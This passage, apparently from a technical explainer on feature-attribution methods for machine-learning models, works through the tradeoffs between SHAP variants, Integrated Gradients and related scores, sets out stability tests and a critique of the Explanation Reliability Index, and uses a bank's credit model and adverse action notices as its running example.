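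This is a limited objection to MCI, which its inventors designed as a global score. The requirement is also not always desirable, since a plain average of local scores makes age look irrelevant under model A. The requirement makes more sense when v measures how much the inputs reduce the prediction error.

### The model or the data

The second conflict is between explaining a model and explaining the data. Harel and colleagues require that if a model predicts the outcome perfectly, its scores must equal the scores that describe the data. They combine this with two properties that they attribute to SHAP:

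- An input scores 0 if changing it never changes the model's output.
- If a set of inputs has a value other than 0, at least one input in it has a score other than 0.

Suppose that repayment is exactly 2·age and that X1 and X2 both record age, so the models 2·X1 and 2·X2 both predict repayment perfectly. X2 scores 0 in the first model, and X1 scores 0 in the second. The scores for the data have to match the scores for both models, so X1 and X2 must both score 0. By the last property, every set of inputs then has a value of 0, even though age completely determines repayment.

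The proof is sound, but only the marginal version of SHAP has the first property. The conditional Shapley value satisfies the consistency requirement by crediting a column that the model doesn't use.

The other property can fail for single predictions. In the two-input example from Létoffé and colleagues, input 1 has a Shapley value of 0, even though knowing it alone raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. The property holds when learning another input never lowers v, as with global predictive power.

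The theorem therefore shows that one cannot always give unused inputs a score of 0 and also treat the scores of an accurate model as facts about the world. It doesn't rule out using Shapley values to explain data.

### The total or the slope

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows another conflict, between completeness and weak dependence on the inputs. Attributions cannot have both properties in models made of linear pieces, as many neural networks are. Completeness here again concerns the prediction, not the ranking of every pair. Weak dependence means that the scores stay the same as long as the case remains within one linear piece of the model.

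Efficiency conflicts with weak dependence. Model A is linear everywhere, so weak dependence requires the same scores for applicants at (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2). But efficiency requires each applicant's scores to add up to the model's prediction, which is 3 for the first applicant and 6 for the second.

Srinivas and Fleuret use a broader form of completeness, which requires only that the prediction can be worked out from the scores and inputs together. Even this requirement is too strong in general, because a linear piece with three inputs has three slopes and a constant, and three scores cannot generally convey four separate numbers. For instance, adding 5 to model A's output changes every prediction but leaves its slopes at (2, 0, 1).

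Slopes depend only weakly on the inputs, and Integrated Gradients satisfies efficiency, so an applicant must choose between learning the effect of a small raise and getting scores that add up.

### What each kind of method gives up

| Method | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | Efficiency; a score of 0 for unused inputs | Equal scores for models that agree on all real cases |
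| Conditional Shapley value | Efficiency; equal scores for models that agree on all real cases | A score of 0 for unused inputs; unchanged scores when someone adds a copy |
| Integrated Gradients | Efficiency; a score of 0 for unused inputs | Similar scores for similar cases; equal scores for models that agree on all real cases |
| Slopes | The same scores throughout a linear piece | Efficiency; credit for effects that have levelled off |
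| Removing an input and refitting | A score of 0 for inputs that add nothing to the rest | Efficiency; credit for either of two copies |
| Largest contribution (MCI) | Unchanged scores when someone adds a copy | Efficiency; global scores that are averages of local ones |
| Shapley value based on sufficient sets | A score of 0 exactly for inputs that no minimal guarantee needs | Information about the size of an effect |
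| Shapley value for groups | Efficiency; unchanged scores when someone adds a copy to a group | A separate score for each input |
| Average over retrained models | More stable rankings after retraining | Faithfulness to the model in use; an order for inputs that matter equally |
| Orderings that hold in every good model | Faithfulness to every good model | An order for every pair |

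## How can a method be tested before its explanations are relied on?

Proofs about an explanation method may not hold for the program a bank runs, which has its own settings and approximations, so the bank should also test directly for the properties it needs. The five tests below cover most of these properties. Each test changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, so that the bank can tell what caused any change in the scores.

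| Test | Keep fixed | Measure | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with new sampling seeds | Model, applicant, background sample | Changes in the scores and the main reasons | Too few samples, or tied inputs |
| Retrain with new seeds | Data, training settings, explanation method | How often two inputs swap places | The ranking depends on luck in training |
| Add an exact copy of an input | The model at first; then refit it | The original's score, the total for both copies, all other scores | Importance depends on how many columns record the same thing |
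| Add an input the model ignores | The model and the other inputs | The new input's score | Estimation error, or credit for inputs outside the model |
| Compare two models that agree on all the data | Data and explanation method | The difference between the explanations | The scores depend on cases that never occur |

Suppose the bank reruns an explanation 20 times and gets the main reason on file every time. The true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%, because even at that rate 20 agreements in a row would happen 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 5% with the same confidence, the bank needs 59 reruns without a disagreement. It should then repeat the test with new background samples, because reusing one sample hides the error that comes from it.

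When the bank tests a method by copying an input, it has to copy the column in the background sample too. Real copies have the same average there, so in the model X1·X2, an applicant at (2, 2) gets equal marginal SHAP scores for both inputs. If X1 instead averages 0 in the background sample and X2 averages 1, the scores differ by 2. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* presents a case like this as proof that SHAP treats copies unequally, but the inputs in that case are not real copies.

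The bank also has to decide before the test what counts as a failure. If the conditional score of age falls from 2 to 1 when the birthdate column is added, the method is only splitting a fixed total between the two columns. A change in that total, or in the score for income, is more worrying, because even reporting age and birthdate as one group would not remove the effect of the copy.

One test is to add an input that the model ignores, preferably a column of random numbers, which should score 0 with either value function, apart from sampling error. Suppose a program estimates conditional values by looking for exact matches, and the bank records age and income in broad bands, so most applicants have plenty of matches. Nobody shares the applicant's random number, so every set that includes it appears to be worth the full 3 points. For our usual applicant, the random column then scores 1.17,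 each age column 0.67 and income 0.5, so the program would report the random numbers as the main reason.

**Comparing models that agree.** If two columns are identical, the bank can turn model A into model C by making it read the other column. An engineer would want the two models' explanations to differ and a scientist would want them to match, so the bank should first decide what it wants the explanations for. If neither result would change what the bank does, it can skip this test.

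### Testing the order of two inputs after retraining

Caraker and colleagues give the example of annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which they say typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. To test whether two such inputs have a stable order, the bank trains M models with different seeds, where M is at least 5. It must check that the models really differ, since XGBoost's default settings can produce identical ones. It then subtracts one input's global score from the other's in each model and calculates

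Z = mean difference / (s / √M)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Caraker and colleagues call the pair unstable if Z is below 1.96, ignoring its sign.

Suppose income's score minus the debt ratio's score is 0.4, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 in five models. The mean difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation s is 0.255, so the standard error is 0.114 and Z is 0.88. With Z this low, the bank should not report that income matters more than the debt ratio.

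With only five models, the threshold of 1.96 is too lenient. If the differences are normally distributed, two equally important inputs will appear to have a stable order in about 12% of tests, not the intended 5%. A threshold of 2.78 brings the rate down to 5%.

If 50 models had the same mean and standard deviation as these five, Z would be 2.77 and the pair would pass, but a single retrained model would still reverse the order about 35% of the time. Z grows with the number of models because it measures how precisely the bank knows the average difference. The reversal rate for single models depends on the mean divided by s, which is 0.39 here and would have to be at least 1.64 to keep reversals to 5%. The bank should therefore report that ratio, or the share of models that reverse the order, alongside Z.

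Caraker and colleagues also offer a quicker screen that looks for unstable pairs using a single model. They report that 94% of the pairs it flagged in one dataset of breast tumours were unstable. The screen works only for tree-based models.

Precision also depends on how common unstable pairs are. A screen that flags 80% of unstable pairs and 5% of stable ones has a precision of 94% if half of all pairs are unstable, but only 46% if one pair in twenty is. Precision also doesn't count the unstable pairs that a screen misses, so a bank shouldn't treat a pair as stable just because the screen did not flag it.

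### The Explanation Reliability Index

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* combines several such tests into one index. It starts from four axioms:

- Small random changes to a case should change its explanation only slightly.
- When two inputs become redundant, merging them should leave the explanation consistent.
- Small updates to a model should change its explanations only slightly.
- A small shift in the population should change the average explanation only slightly.

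For each axiom, one makes the change in question, measures the distance between the old and new explanations, and averages over many such changes. If the average distance, or drift, is Δ, the index is

reliability = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Reliability falls as drift rises, from 1 at a drift of 0 to 0.5 at a drift of 1 and 0.1 at a drift of 9. Another version measures drift between consecutive moments in a time series. If distances lie between 0 and 1, estimating the drift to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 random changes by the paper's formula, though its table gives about 600.

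With ordinary distance, the reliability depends on the units of the prediction. A drift of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.8. If the bank multiplies all its credit scores by 100, the drift becomes 25 and the reliability falls to 0.04, although the explanations are no less stable. Cosine distance avoids this because it compares only the proportions of an explanation's scores, but it cannot detect a doubling of every score.

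The accompanying benchmark, ERI-Bench, applies the index to neural networks trained on brain recordings, movement data from smartphones, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs. The drifts for the first three, in that order, are:

| Method | Noise in the case | Redundant inputs | Next moment in time | Next version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.95 | 0.68, 0.32, 0.93 |
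| SHAP for neural networks | 0.95, 0.76, 0.98 | 0.91, 0.76, 0.98 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.88 | 0.84, −0.29, 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.78, 0.93 |
| Shuffling an input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.47, 0.42, 0.94 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.93 |
| Random scores | 7.07, 32.56, 6.36 | 7.09, 31.79, 5.65 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.44 |

At face value, the four common methods have reliabilities of only about 0.5 to 0.6 for noise and redundancy. SHAP does slightly better than the others. For all four, explanations are much less stable over time on the electricity demand dataset than on the other two.

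These figures are hard to trust, however. One of SHAP's distances is −0.29, but a distance cannot be negative. Random scores are reported to move by 7.07 when a brain recording changes slightly but hardly at all from one moment to the next, which would make them almost perfectly reliable over time. Integrated Gradients has a reliability of 0.50 for noise in the table but 0.99 on the photographs. Some columns may contain similarities instead of distances. Higher numbers would then be better, and the conclusions for those columns would reverse.

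The benchmark also gives MCIR, which the same researchers developed, a drift of exactly 0 everywhere. The paper states that this is "by construction", so it is not a measurement.

### Does the index penalise an equal split?

To test redundancy, the index compares two explanations. One comes from the data with both copies, after deleting the copy's score. The other comes from the data after merging the copies into one input. For a bank with a single age column and the model 2·age + income, our usual applicant's scores are 2 for age and 1 for income. Starting from two age columns, with birthdate as the copy, the index gives different results depending on whether one deletes the copy's score or adds it to the original's:

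| Scores for age, birthdate, income | Reliability if deleted | Reliability if added |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1): credit split equally | 0.50 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 1): all credit to age | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 1): all credit to birthdate | 0.33 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 1): full credit to both | 1 | 0.33 |

The index penalises an equal split. It also penalises a method that gives all the credit to birthdate, but only because the test happens to label birthdate as the copy. Deleting the score suits methods that satisfy duplication invariance, such as MCI, which give both columns full credit. Adding it suits methods that satisfy efficiency, such as the Shapley value. A bank should choose the version that matches the property it wants.

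*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* is inconsistent about whether equal scores for two copies of an input satisfy the redundancy axiom. In one proof, equal scores satisfy it. Another proof concludes that mutual information violates the axiom because it gives both copies the same positive score, even though deleting one of those scores leaves the other as it would be without the copy.

MCIR's perfect result is doubtful too. MCIR gives exact copies a score of 0, but age would have a positive score once the two age columns were merged, so the drift cannot be 0.

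### Stable but useless explanations

An explainer that always returns (1, 1, 1) has a drift of 0 in every test that leaves the number of inputs the same, so its reliability is a perfect 1. The paper acknowledges this and includes such an explainer in a comparison. It measures usefulness by R², where 1 means that the inputs an explainer ranks highest predict the outcome perfectly:

| Explainer | Reliability over time | Usefulness (R²) |
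|---|---|---|
| Slope times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Based only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution for every case | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Same vector for every case | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The paper concludes that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. But the least reliable explainer in this comparison was the most useful, so reliability over time does not seem necessary. If the inputs and predictions change quickly, a good explanation should change with them.

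The index therefore needs to be paired with a test of faithfulness. The paper suggests one possible condition, which requires the explanations of two predictions to differ by at least a fixed multiple of the difference between the predictions. An explainer that always returns the same scores fails this condition, but one that always attributes the whole prediction to birthdate meets it, regardless of the model.

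A better test is to change the model in a known way. If the bank doubles the weight of income in model A, the marginal score of income for our usual applicant should rise from 1 to 2 and the other scores should stay the same. Both of these bad explainers fail this test. The right answer depends on the value function, so the bank should work it out by hand for a simple model before it runs the program.

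### Reasons for refusing a loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, which lenders give in an adverse action notice. Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable rankings undermine these notices. In their example, income ranks as the top factor in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio in the other half, so the reason in the notice depends on the training seed.

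Such a notice may still be correct, because income may have been the main reason in the model used to refuse the applicant. Retraining shows that another model could have led to a different reason, which matters for claims about what drives repayment and for the bank if it is choosing between the two models. The rerun test and the ignored-input test matter more for the notice itself, because they can reveal a reason that came from sampling noise or from an input the model never used.

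A swap between income and the debt ratio also matters less if the notice lists both, because the applicant gets the same information whichever comes first. The bank should therefore count how often the set of stated reasons changes, as well as how often the top reason does.

### What to report with the scores

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions of single predictions. The checklist is meant to make researchers state the assumptions behind their scores, because different methods often disagree. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5.

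They organise these assumptions around five choices. A bank that uses marginal Shapley values could report them like this:

| Choice | Question it answers | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for an input to be unknown? | Marginal: drawn without regard to the known inputs |
| Reference | What does the method compare the applicant with? | 1,000 past applicants, with an average prediction of 0 |
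| Path | Through which intermediate cases does it move? | Not used; needed for Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered cases count as nearby? | Not used; needed for LIME |
| Conservation rule | What does it pass back through the network? | Not used; needed for DeepLIFT and LRP |

These answers let somebody else calculate the same quantity but don't show how far to trust it. The bank should also identify the exact model, the software version and the number of samples, and report how much the scores varied between reruns. It should list the groups of correlated inputs and give the total score for each. It should also say whether the scores describe the model in use or are meant to describe borrowers in general, because only the second claim needs to hold after the model is retrained.

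Test results belong in the report even when they are unfavourable. For the five models above, the bank could write that income ranked above the debt ratio in three models and below it in two, with a Z of 0.88, so it does not report an order for the pair.
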